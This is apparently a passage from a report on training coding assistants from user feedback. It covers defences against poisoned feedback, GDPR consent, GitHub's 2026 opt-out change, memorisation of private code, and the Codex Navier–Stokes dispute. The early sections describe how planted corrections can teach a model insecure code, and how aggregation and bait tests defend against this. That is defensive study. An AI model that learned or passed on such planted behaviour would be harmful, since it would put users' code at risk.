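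Kongsilp also used a customer-service benchmark in which the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The reviewer read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Programmers can likewise sincerely approve code with a hidden flaw, so checking their feedback can't replace checking the code.

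### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation limits an attacker's influence without identifying the attacker. It comes mainly from distributed training, in which each participant proposes a change to the model's weights and a server combines the proposals. Suppose four honest participants propose changes of 2, 2, 3 and 3 to one weight, and an attacker proposes 100. The average is 22, but the median is 3, close to the honest participants' average of 2.5.

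The protection depends on how similar the honest participants' proposals are. If they propose −10, −9, 9 and 10, their average is 0, but adding the attacker's 100 makes the median 9. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) states that, in general, if honest participants are in the majority, the variance of their proposals limits how far a robust aggregate can be from their average, and the error is zero only when they all agree.

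Two experiments show that this protection weakens when honest participants differ from one another. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors pooled their estimates of how differently a system treats two groups of people. With an attacker among them, the median's error stayed below 0.03 when the honest auditors had asked similar questions, but it reached 0.25 when their questions differed widely. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) compared 11 methods and found that filters based on similarity failed when honest participants held very different data. One such filter accepted malicious contributions more often than honest ones. Programmers work in many languages and on very different projects, so their feedback probably varies at least as much.

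An attacker also needs a majority only among the users whose feedback is being compared. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) notes that if each round uses a random sample of participants, attackers will sometimes outnumber honest participants in a round, and no method that uses only that round's data can then reliably tell them apart. The same can happen when a coding tool collects feedback on a rare library. If only five accounts give feedback on it and three belong to an attacker, the attacker has a majority even if the tool has a million honest users.

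A related defence changes the training loss. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed preferences. The provider has to guess that number, and the method doesn't address malicious code in a correction.

### Tests before release and rollback

Release tests, like those Cursor runs on each checkpoint, are the next safeguard, but a general benchmark may not reveal poisoning. When Hillel and colleagues planted false statements in the training data, the model's score on a short knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A provider therefore needs to test for particular dangers, such as insecure connections and unknown packages, in many contexts.

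*Bait* (2026) tests the source of the rewards rather than the finished model. During reinforcement learning, the provider slips some openly harmful responses in among the model's own and computes

δ = (average reward of the bait) − (average reward of the other responses).

If the bait earns 0.8 on average and the other responses earn 0.4, δ is 0.4. A value of zero or more suggests that the reward favours harm, and the training program then penalises learning from that group of responses. The method would catch a user who rewards anything dangerous, but probably not one who rewards a single subtle flaw and otherwise behaves normally. It also suits automatic reward sources better than people, since a provider can't responsibly offer programmers dangerous code to see whether they accept it.

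If a bad checkpoint gets through, the provider can roll back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this limits the damage only after somebody notices the problem. The provider must also have recorded which feedback went into which checkpoint. Otherwise the poisoned samples stay in the dataset, and the model learns the same behaviour again in the next training run.

### An honest minority that looks like an attack

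Suppose a hospital's programmers maintain devices that can communicate only through an old, insecure protocol. Whenever the assistant suggests a modern protocol, they replace it with the old one. Their corrections could be identical to the poisoned ones that Sun and colleagues used to plant an insecure protocol. The programmers are trustworthy and sincere, but a model that learned the correction without its context would put other users at risk by suggesting the insecure protocol to them.

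Banning the hospital's programmers would be unfair, but their correction is unsafe to accept without context. The provider could keep the correction only together with the files that show why the old protocol is necessary, or store it for the hospital's use alone. It could also demand stronger evidence for any change that weakens security, whoever sends it. The hospital would then get worse suggestions for a while, which is acceptable when security is at stake. That reason doesn't justify filtering out a harmless preference, such as blind programmers' preference for code that is easier to follow with a screen reader.

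An overall error rate can hide how filtering affects such groups. In the base-rate example, the detector wrongly flagged 9,999 honest samples, or 1%. All of those false flags could fall on a group that makes up 2% of users. That group would send about 20,000 samples, so half of its feedback would be wrongly flagged. Each member would get about 50 flags, far above the limit of ten that seemed safe.

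*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that common spam filters tend to remove dissenters. It tested the filters on two datasets of opinions in which 15% and 19% of the raters were known spammers. On one dataset, two of the three filters helped slightly if they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. On the other, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. Most spammers' answers looked like those of honest raters, and the recognisable spammers tended to repeat one answer. The filters treat erratic answers as a sign of spam, but honest raters' answers varied more.

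Discarding disagreement between raters can also make the model worse. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining conflicting ratings before training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Agreement between raters is therefore a poor measure of data quality. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a team can raise its agreement score by removing the people who disagree.

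*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model for separating dissent from spam. The model assumes that each group of raters has its own correct answer to a question, and that each rater either gives the group's answer or answers carelessly. If members of a small group agree, the model treats their answer as a real difference of opinion. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer for everybody.

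A coding tool could group users by programming language or project type, which would be less intrusive than collecting personal characteristics. But Ivey and colleagues found the method less accurate for the minority, mainly because too few of its members answered some questions. Small groups are also the easiest for an attacker to take over, because ten fake accounts that agree with one another would look just like a minority with its own view.

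Even if a provider could detect all insincere feedback, it would still have considerable power over what the model learns, because it can choose who rates which replies. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used past ratings to make this choice for chatbot replies, without changing anyone's judgement or the number of replies each person rated. The share of new replies that the trained model called unsafe rose from about 16% to 72% in one comparison, but only from 0% to 5% in another. In a separate task, rating hazards in road videos, they reduced this influence by making some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings.

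A provider could reserve part of each training set for feedback drawn at random, before applying any trust scores. Attackers' feedback could get into this part too, but its size would limit how much of that feedback was used in training. The provider could then compare a model trained on this part with one trained on the filtered feedback, to measure which users received worse suggestions because of the filters.

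## What users consent to when a coding tool trains on their sessions

A provider that moderates feedback for training assumes that it is free to train on that feedback. Besides the programmer's verdict on a suggestion, a coding session may include their prompts, large parts of a private project, and comments that name colleagues. Whether the programmer has agreed to share all this depends on what counts as agreement.

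### Consent, terms of service and opt-outs

Consent to training is valid if it is informed, specific, free and revocable. It is informed if programmers know what the provider collects, who receives it and what happens to it. It is specific if they agree to training separately from using the tool, because a model must receive code to complete it but doesn't have to be trained on that code. Consent is free if programmers can refuse without losing something they need, and revocable if they can withdraw it later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also requires a clear affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

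Users usually accept a tool's terms of service with one click for the whole contract, so the click is weak evidence of what they think about training. Under an opt-out, they may not have done anything. A programmer who leaves the setting on may be glad to contribute, may not care, or may never have heard of it, and the provider can't tell which from the setting alone.

| Arrangement | What the user does | If the user does nothing | Is it consent? |
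|---|---|---|---|
| A separate question about training | Answers yes | No training | Yes, if the user is informed and can freely refuse and withdraw |
| Terms of service | Accepts the whole contract | No access to the tool | Not to training in particular |
| Opt-out | Leaves a setting on | Training | No |
| Legitimate interest | Nothing, but may object | Training, if the company's interests are not outweighed | No, it is an alternative to consent |

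### Legitimate interest in European law

The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Personal data means information about an identifiable person, such as a log tied to a programmer's account or a colleague's email address in a comment. An algorithm in the same file usually isn't personal data if nothing links it to a person, so the GDPR generally doesn't protect it, even if it is valuable to the company that owns it.

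The main guidance on AI training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB adopted the opinion after the Irish regulator asked for a common position. The opinion sets out a three-step test, and a company must pass every step.

First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, so improving a code assistant would probably meet this condition.

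Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve it just as effectively. This is harder for a code assistant to show, because JetBrains did Mellum's preference training without user feedback and Zed relied on volunteers. Simulated users are still a poor substitute for real ones, but a provider would need to explain why volunteers and artificial data are not enough.

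Third, the regulator weighs the company's interest against those of the people concerned, and asks what those people could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users can reasonably expect it. It also considers whether the data adjust the service only for the same user or change it for every customer. A programmer may well expect a tool to remember that they prefer short variable names without expecting their correction to shape what it suggests to other users.

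The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment about Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest. But the court doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights in that case, because of the scale and impact of the processing and because users could not reasonably expect it. A coding tool normally collects less about someone's private life, so a court might decide differently.

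If the balance seems to favour the users, a company can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. This opt-out goes further than the ordinary right to object, under which people must give reasons relating to their own situation and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

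The waiting period conflicts with live training like Composer's, which depends on recent user reactions. A programmer who shares the wrong project on Friday and realises it on Monday would need a delay of at least three days to withdraw it before training.

### A reform that would settle the legal basis

Since November 2025, EU institutions have been debating a European Commission proposal to add an article to the GDPR that would expressly allow this use of legitimate interest for AI. In April 2026 the member states still opposed the idea, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They later accepted a version of the article, numbered 88bis, in the common position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October.

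The article is still a proposal. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies already often rely on legitimate interest for training, though this is legally contested. The new article would confirm that they don't need consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and those people could object.

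The privacy group noyb is much more critical of the text. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the article would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as overriding, and that the safeguards the Council added already apply to all processing. If noyb is right, the third step of the test would largely disappear, along with the question of what programmers expected. That reading seems too strong, because Cornelißen describes the article as referring to the existing rule that contains the balancing test. But once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest, users will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have expected the training.

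Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, notes that the member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. A narrower definition could have put some coding sessions outside the GDPR.

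### GitHub's change of April 2026

GitHub is the clearest example of a coding tool company that changed its default. At the beginning of March 2026, it still said that it did not train on data from any plan, according to Classmethod's developer blog. On 25 March it announced that from 24 April it would train on the interaction data of users on Copilot's individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless they opted out. Users therefore had 30 days' notice, which is what GitHub promises in its terms for important changes.

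GitHub lists what the programme may and may not use:

| Data | Used for training by default? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, and suggestions the user accepted or modified | Yes |
| Code around the cursor, comments and documentation | Yes |
| File names, repository structure and navigation patterns | Yes |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Yes |
| Private code that Copilot processes during use | Yes |
| Private code in storage that no AI feature has received | No |
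| Issues and discussions | No |
| Sessions on Business or Enterprise plans, or in enterprise-owned repositories | No |
| Sessions of users who have opted out | No |

Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect these data for product improvement did not have to opt out again. Students and teachers with a free Pro plan are also exempt, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*. GitHub reserved the right to add other products, and Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* now lists the Max plan as covered.

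Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, users who don't opt out grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. GitHub promises not to give the data to outside AI companies for their own training, and says that an opt-out also binds its affiliates. For people in the European Economic Area and the UK, it names legitimate interest as its legal basis for developing AI, so it doesn't claim that users there have consented.

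The arrangement still meets some of the conditions for consent. Users can refuse without losing any of Copilot's features. The setting applies specifically to training, and users can change it at any time. GitHub also published a detailed list of the data, so a user who reads the announcement is reasonably well informed. But users don't have to read it or do anything else before training begins, so there is no affirmative act of consent.

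A programmer who has opted out of training may still press thumbs down to report a bad answer. Under GitHub's rules, that click should not bring the session back into training, because the rules exclude all interaction data from users who have opted out, and interaction data includes ratings. Another provider could treat every rating as permission to use the whole conversation. Users would need to know this before they clicked, because most would think they were only commenting on one answer.

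### Private repositories at rest and in use

GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the code it stores for their owners. When someone uses Copilot in a private repository, however, Copilot has to process some of that code, and GitHub may train on this input unless the user has opted out. GitHub's terms of service define input as any content or context provided to an AI feature, including attachments, conversation history and code in the user's workspace.

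Suppose a private project has 500 files. While a programmer types in one of them, the completion tool might receive that file and a few passages from others. If the programmer then asks an agent to rename a function throughout the project, the agent might read 80 files. GitHub could train on those 80 files, but not on the other 420. If the agent reads another 100 files for the next task, GitHub could train on those too, and only 320 would remain excluded.

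The boundary therefore depends on which code the tool needed rather than how sensitive the code is. This boundary was more useful when assistants only completed the current line. An agent may choose which files to open, so a programmer who approves a task may not know in advance what they are sharing. A list of the files each session made available for training would help, especially if the programmer could remove some before training began.

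GitHub is open about the distinction, writing that it used the phrase "at rest" deliberately and that Copilot needs interaction data to run. That is a good reason to process the code during a session, but not a reason to train on it later. Users can reasonably agree to the processing and refuse the training, which the opt-out allows.

According to heise, GitHub also restricts access to the data to authorised staff who work on model improvement and safety, apart from access for logging and auditing, and uses filters to remove passwords, access keys and personal data. These measures reduce the harm if a user has shared something by mistake, but they aren't evidence that the user wanted to share it.

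### Other coding tools

GitHub calls its approach established industry practice and, heise reports, points to similar conditions at Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains. Opt-outs are common among general chatbots. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses and let users opt out.

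The terms that apply to users of OpenAI's agent Codex depend on their accounts, so two programmers can use it on the same project under different terms. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, ChatGPT's terms and privacy policy cover people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, unless the account belongs to a business or educational plan, in which case the corresponding business agreement applies.

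Industry practice varies. Zed and Augment Code collected data only from customers who had opted in, and both reported improvements, so a company can develop a completion model without collecting everyone's data by default. A company that trains live, as Cursor does, would lose more if few users opted in.

Settings with the same name can also have different effects. One provider might delete sessions after a month, while another might keep them for years and use them to train future models. A programmer comparing tools therefore needs to check the default setting, which accounts are exempt, how long the provider keeps sessions, and whether a rating overrides the opt-out.

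### The case for including users by default

GitHub's argument is that real use makes the models better, that better models help all developers, and that anyone who objects can refuse.

As evidence for the first premise, GitHub cites a rise in acceptance rates in several programming languages after it added Microsoft employees' interaction data to training. Along with other companies' results, this supports collecting such data, but not any particular consent default, because GitHub achieved the improvement without its customers' sessions.

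GitHub's better argument is that it wants data from a wider range of uses. Microsoft's employees are not typical of programmers, and neither are volunteers, who are often enthusiasts. Including users by default produces a broader sample, but GitHub leaves out business customers, so the model will still learn less from large commercial projects.

The second premise is true in that a better model is available to everyone, but business customers and individuals who opt out get it without contributing data. GitHub says it exempts business customers because its contracts with them forbid training on their data. A commenter on Hacker News defended such exemptions as standard in business software, but added that code feels more sensitive because it may belong to the user's employer. The exemption may be ordinary, but it gives customers who can negotiate a contract a protection that other users get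 only if they find the opt-out in a menu.

Some users in GitHub's discussion asked for a discount in return for their data. A discount would share the benefit more fairly, but it would also make refusal more expensive. A small one would hardly matter to most professionals, but if only people who allowed training could afford the tool, their consent would no longer be voluntary.

The third premise depends on whether people notice that they have a choice. Suppose a tool has 1,000 users, of whom 300 don't want the provider to train on their sessions, and half of each group misses the announcement. With an opt-out, the provider trains on 150 people's sessions against their wishes. With an opt-in, it loses the sessions of 350 people who would have willingly shared them.

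The opt-in produces more errors in this example, but it is the better default for entire files of private code because its errors are easier to correct. A willing user who missed the announcement can join later, whereas an unwilling user may find that the model has already learned from their sessions. The balance would change if hardly anyone objected or if the data were harmless.

A provider could also avoid setting a default by asking everyone to choose between two equally prominent answers before their next session. The law firm Noerr supports using legitimate interest for AI training and considers consent barely workable in practice. Its objection to consent is convincing for text from the public web, because a company may be unable to find the authors, but a coding tool has an account for each user and can ask them while they are using it. The EDPB makes the related point that people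 are easier to inform when there is a direct link with them.

The argument from shared benefit can therefore support a company's claim of legitimate interest, and an easy opt-out strengthens that claim. But neither shows that users who did nothing have consented.

### When the code belongs to someone else

A contractor with a personal Copilot Pro plan might leave training on because they are happy to share a hobby project, and also use the account to work on a client's payment software. Users have complained to GitHub that the opt-out applies to the whole account. The contractor therefore can't exclude only the client's repository.

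GitHub doesn't use the contractor's sessions for training if the code is in a repository that belongs to the client's enterprise on GitHub. That exclusion doesn't apply if the contractor has copied the code into their own repository, or if the client is a small firm without an enterprise account. The client may never learn that the sessions could be used for training.

GitHub's terms make users responsible for having the right to post content they did not create. This helps decide who is to blame afterwards, but it doesn't give a contractor's client a choice. The contractor's consent, however well informed, cannot replace the client's permission, so contractors should turn training off before opening a client's code or use an account the client provides.

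Washington State University has a similar rule for its own code. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot only through business or enterprise licences that the university manages. People may use a personal plan on the university's code only if they have disabled training and obtained prior written approval. The university can't change the settings of personal accounts, so this rule works only if everybody follows it.

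A programmer's decision to opt out of training may not cover their code when a colleague opens it. Suppose the programmer has written most of a file, including a comment with their name and telephone number, and a colleague opens it using Copilot on a personal plan with training left on. GitHub excludes the sessions of users who have opted out, but this session belongs to the colleague, who has not. GitHub's filters may remove the name and number, but they would leave the code.

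The terms distinguish between a user's own content and code that other people created, but they define input to include any code in the workspace, whoever wrote it. Under European law, the author of the comment has a stronger objection than the Copilot user, because the author took no part in the session and had little reason to expect that GitHub would learn from it. GitHub would also find it harder to inform the author, because it may not know who they are.

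A project-level setting would solve both problems. The owner could add a file telling coding tools not to train on the repository, and the tools would follow it no matter who opened the code. Website owners already use robots.txt files to refuse automated collection, and the EDPB lists respect for such files among its safeguards for data that companies gather from the web. The setting would also address the complaint that users can't opt out for a single repository.

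### Withdrawal after training

Some users change their minds after training has begun. GitHub says that once a user opts out, it stops collecting data from that point onward. Users can separately ask it to delete their personal data. How much this achieves depends on how far the data have travelled:

| Where the session is | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| In storage, before training | Delete it, with no effect on any model |
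| In a store of examples that the tool adds to prompts | Delete it, so that the tool stops using it at once |
| In a dataset that has already trained a model | Delete it, so that later training runs do not use it |
| In a model's weights | Retrain without it, or try to remove its influence |
| In code the model wrote for other users | Very little |

A user's sessions are hard to remove from a model's weights because each example changes the weights slightly, along with millions of other examples. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training, since there is no obvious way to take out one person's contribution. Continuous training adds to the problem. If a tool produces a new checkpoint every five hours and a user withdraws after ten days, their sessions may have contributed to as many as 48 checkpoints. Every later checkpoint also starts from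 weights that those sessions helped to shape.

Under the GDPR, a provider must stop using a user's data once the user withdraws consent, but the withdrawal does not make earlier training on that data unlawful. Whether the provider may keep using the trained model depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data.

The EDPB treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, directly or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. If a model meets that standard and runs without processing personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the training was unlawful. A programmer whose style has made the model slightly more likely to write one kind of loop would therefore have little hope of forcing the provider to retrain it, but would have a much stronger case if the model could reproduce their name and telephone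 number.

The EDPB suggests that companies let people report such cases and show how to reproduce them, so that the company can test ways to remove the data from the model. This is a sensible remedy for personal details that somebody has found, but it is less useful for code that a model has stored and nobody has yet extracted, because the user has no output to report.

Retraining a large model whenever one person withdraws would be disproportionate in most cases. A provider can still make a narrower promise to keep sessions out of training for a few weeks while users review them, to record which sessions went into which checkpoint, and to leave out withdrawn sessions whenever it starts again from a fresh base model. The influence of a withdrawn session would then end when the last model trained on it left service, provided the company had not used that model's output to train the next one.

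## Private code: ownership, secrecy and leakage

A provider can have a user's valid consent and still train on code the user had no right to share. Suppose a programmer at a delivery company opens a 12-line function in a coding tool. The function calculates prices with the company's unpublished formula, part of which came from a supplier that made the company promise not to pass it on. The programmer may hold none of the three interests involved, which are ownership of the code, the company's interest in keeping its formula secret, and the supplier's interest in keeping its part confidential.

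### Three interests in one snippet

Copyright protects the wording of the code, but not the ideas or methods behind it. Someone who learns a formula from the code and writes a new function from scratch doesn't normally infringe.

A contractual duty of confidence is a promise not to disclose certain information or use it for other purposes. It can cover the formula as well as the text. But a contract mainly binds the people who signed it, so the supplier cannot enforce it against a stranger who gets the formula from a model.

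US and EU law both define a trade secret roughly as information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Like a duty of confidence, trade secret law can protect an idea, but it doesn't stop a competitor from working it out independently.

| Interest | What it protects | Who usually holds it when an employee uses a coding tool | What ends it |
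|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The wording of the code | The employer | Time, usually decades after the author's death |
| Duty of confidence | Whatever the promise covers | Whoever received the promise, such as the employer, a client or a supplier | The terms of the contract, and often publication |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that is not generally known | The business that controls the information | General knowledge of it, or a failure to take reasonable steps |

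A contractor often keeps the copyright until they sign it over, while the client holds the other two interests.

Copyright may matter less as agents write more of the code. US copyright law requires a human author, so a function that an agent wrote from a one-line request may have no copyright, though the formula inside it can still be a trade secret.

### What the terms of service can license

Under GitHub's terms, users keep ownership of their content and give GitHub only a licence to train on it. Only someone who holds the rights can grant that licence, so an employee with a personal account usually can't license their employer's code, whatever they agreed to. Even if the delivery company granted a licence, it would still be bound by its promise to the supplier.

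Using a coding tool doesn't automatically destroy a trade secret. Companies routinely store secrets with suppliers that have agreed to keep them confidential, and a business subscription that rules out training can work the same way. A personal account with training left on is much harder to defend as a reasonable step to protect the secret, because the provider may use the code to improve a model that competitors also use. A court would probably also consider the company's other precautions, such as a ban on personal accounts.

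Without a licence from someone entitled to grant one, a provider in the US may argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright. A federal judge in California accepted that argument for Meta's training on books. The 13 writers who brought the case have asked for permission to appeal, arguing that courts have reached different results, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Fair use would not excuse a breach of confidence or the misuse of a trade secret.

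### Three ways for code to leak

A model that has memorised private code can reproduce it word for word. A competitor might type the first line of the pricing function and receive the other 11 lines. The model has to get every token right. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it writes the whole passage in about 61% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, the figure is 0.5%, but someone who tries a thousand times should still get about five copies.

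A model can also reuse an idea without copying the code that expressed it. The competitor asks for a pricing function and gets the same formula in another programming language, with different variable names. A filter that compares outputs with the training text would find nothing. Copyright probably wouldn't protect the formula, but the delivery company could lose its advantage.

Code can leak by a third route, without any training, when a careless employee, a software fault or an attacker exposes session logs. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Opting out of training does not prevent this kind of leak, because the provider may still store the session to run the service.

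In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Willison (2026) separates the first two routes. He asks whether a secret key that Codex happens to read could turn up in somebody else's session, and whether a company's plans, discussed with ChatGPT, could help a competitor who asks about them six months later. Someone at OpenAI told him that the company takes great pains to prevent the first kind of leak, but would not describe how. Searching for exact copies can help with keys, but not with plans that the model has paraphrased.

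### How much code models memorise

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training example and checking whether it produces the rest. Lawyers for The New York Times ran this test on news articles for a court exhibit, *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023), and GPT-4 continued each article with long identical passages. The exhibit is evidence that GPT-4 memorised some articles, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the lawyers chose the examples.

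*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2024) tested whether code models reproduce their training data. The researchers selected training passages that looked vulnerable to extraction, then tried to get several models to complete them. CodeGen-Mono-16B, an open model with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the selected passages, a rate that can't be applied to its training data as a whole. Larger models memorised more, and passages that mainly contained data were at greater risk of extraction than ordinary code.

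In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead let a code model write freely. They collected 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens each and found more than 40,000 snippets that matched the training data. Text that occurred often in the training data also tended to occur often in the outputs. Much of what a model memorises is therefore likely to be boilerplate such as licence notices, which raises a copyright question at most. A private function in only one company's project is less exposed, unless many of the company's programmers keep sending it to the tool.

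Both studies used public code and models that are now old. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the effect of training on user feedback. It found that a completion model was much less likely to memorise examples used to train a reward model, or used in the reinforcement learning that followed, than examples used to fine-tune the model directly. Learning directly from preference pairs carried a higher risk of memorisation than reinforcement learning. Most of what the model memorised in fine-tuning remained after the later stages.

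This fits how the methods work. If a user's correction contains a confidential constant, fine-tuning like Echo's pushes the model towards writing it. A reward for acceptance makes the model more likely to repeat only text it has already produced. The user's surrounding code affects the update, but the model isn't trained to write it. The model could still copy private code from its input into a suggestion, and if the user accepted it, the reward would make the model more likely to write that code again.

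None of these studies measured memorisation of live feedback from a commercial coding tool. The poisoning experiments give some reason for concern, because a handful of corrections that all taught the same behaviour were enough to make a small model write planted code. A model might similarly learn to reproduce a private function that 20 colleagues edit every week.

### The Codex drafts and the Navier–Stokes proof

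The most prominent dispute over private work in a coding tool concerns mathematics rather than software. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent most of a year studying the equations of fluid flow using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They put their drafts into Codex throughout. Willison dates their breakthrough to 15 August 2026.

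On 8 September the two men published a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). It shows that speeds can become infinite even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. On the same day OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks about fluids with viscosity and carries a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the timing. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems and set the model to work on all the open ones. Around 10,000 agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof by 5 September. OpenAI moved the agents to a further trained version of the model during the effort, so the dispute involves more than one checkpoint.

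Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer about training. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication or accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

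A day later OpenAI was far more definite. It told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why the denial covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now be certain of something it could not rule out before.

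The two statements can both be true. The denial goes back two months from 9 September, to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough but not most of the year's drafts. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, while the earlier statement concerned both men's use of OpenAI's products. One innocent explanation for the two-month limit would be a delay of at least that long between collecting sessions and training on them. OpenAI could then rule out recent prompts with certainty without checking their contents. It has not published the records that would confirm this.

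There is no evidence that the drafts reached the model. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI said the proofs differ considerably, and its agents' own result about the Euler equations involved no outside force.

Even a similar approach would be weak evidence of a leak. Both Buckmaster and Alpöge's work and OpenAI's paper build on published research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The official statement of the prize problem also allows solutions with a smooth outside force (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, so the agents did not need a private draft to try that route. OpenAI learned from the rumour alone that the prize problems might be within reach, which was enough to make it spend millions of dollars, by its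 executives' estimate (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

An earlier dispute of the same kind involved Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden. He and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems in ChatGPT before OpenAI announced on 1 August that its model Astra had constructed the first non-sofic group, an object in algebra. Notebookcheck reports that Thom asked whether those conversations had entered the training data. OpenAI's Mark Sellke replied, "that did not happen", according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*. Thom considers the answer misleading. He thinks OpenAI could flatly deny only that the model had looked up his conversations while solving the problem, and that denying any effect through training would require inspecting the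 training pipeline.

The same distinction applies to another defence in the Navier–Stokes case. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live web access. If he is right, the model didn't get the drafts during those 88 hours, but that doesn't rule out that it had learned from them earlier.

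### Why de-identification doesn't settle it

De-identification removes names, email addresses and account numbers. This helps protect a person's privacy, but a dispute over an idea concerns the idea itself, which stays in the text. If a provider deletes "Buckmaster" from a draft but leaves the construction of the fluid flow, a model can still learn the construction.

It can also make the dispute harder to resolve, because a provider that has cut the link between a session and an account can no longer look up which training examples came from a particular user. This may be why OpenAI at first could not rule out a contribution. *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, ConductAtlas' analysis of the company's terms, notes that content OpenAI has already separated from an account may also stay in its training datasets after the user asks for deletion. The pair could still give their drafts to an auditor, who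 could search the datasets for matching passages but would miss any draft that a model had summarised or rewritten before training.

Several records together could settle most of the question:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each account's plan and settings, and any ratings the user gave | Whether OpenAI's rules allowed training on the sessions |
| The sources of every training dataset | Whether the drafts, or texts derived from them, got in |
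| The datasets behind each checkpoint | Whether a version that worked on the proof had trained on them |
| Logs of staff access | Whether anyone at OpenAI opened the drafts |
| The agents' prompts, messages and retrieved pages | Whether the ideas arrived during the search |

The first record matters because the rules differ by account. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under an enterprise agreement. Even after a user opts out, a thumbs up or down can make the whole conversation available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. ChatGPT's privacy setting also doesn't change Codex's separate control for training on full environments.

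The third record has to include any older models that supplied training material. If an earlier model had been trained on the drafts and had then generated practice problems for the new one, the new model's datasets would contain neither the drafts nor any trace of Codex. OpenAI offered to show the pair the prompts it had used, but those belong in the last row and contain no information about training.

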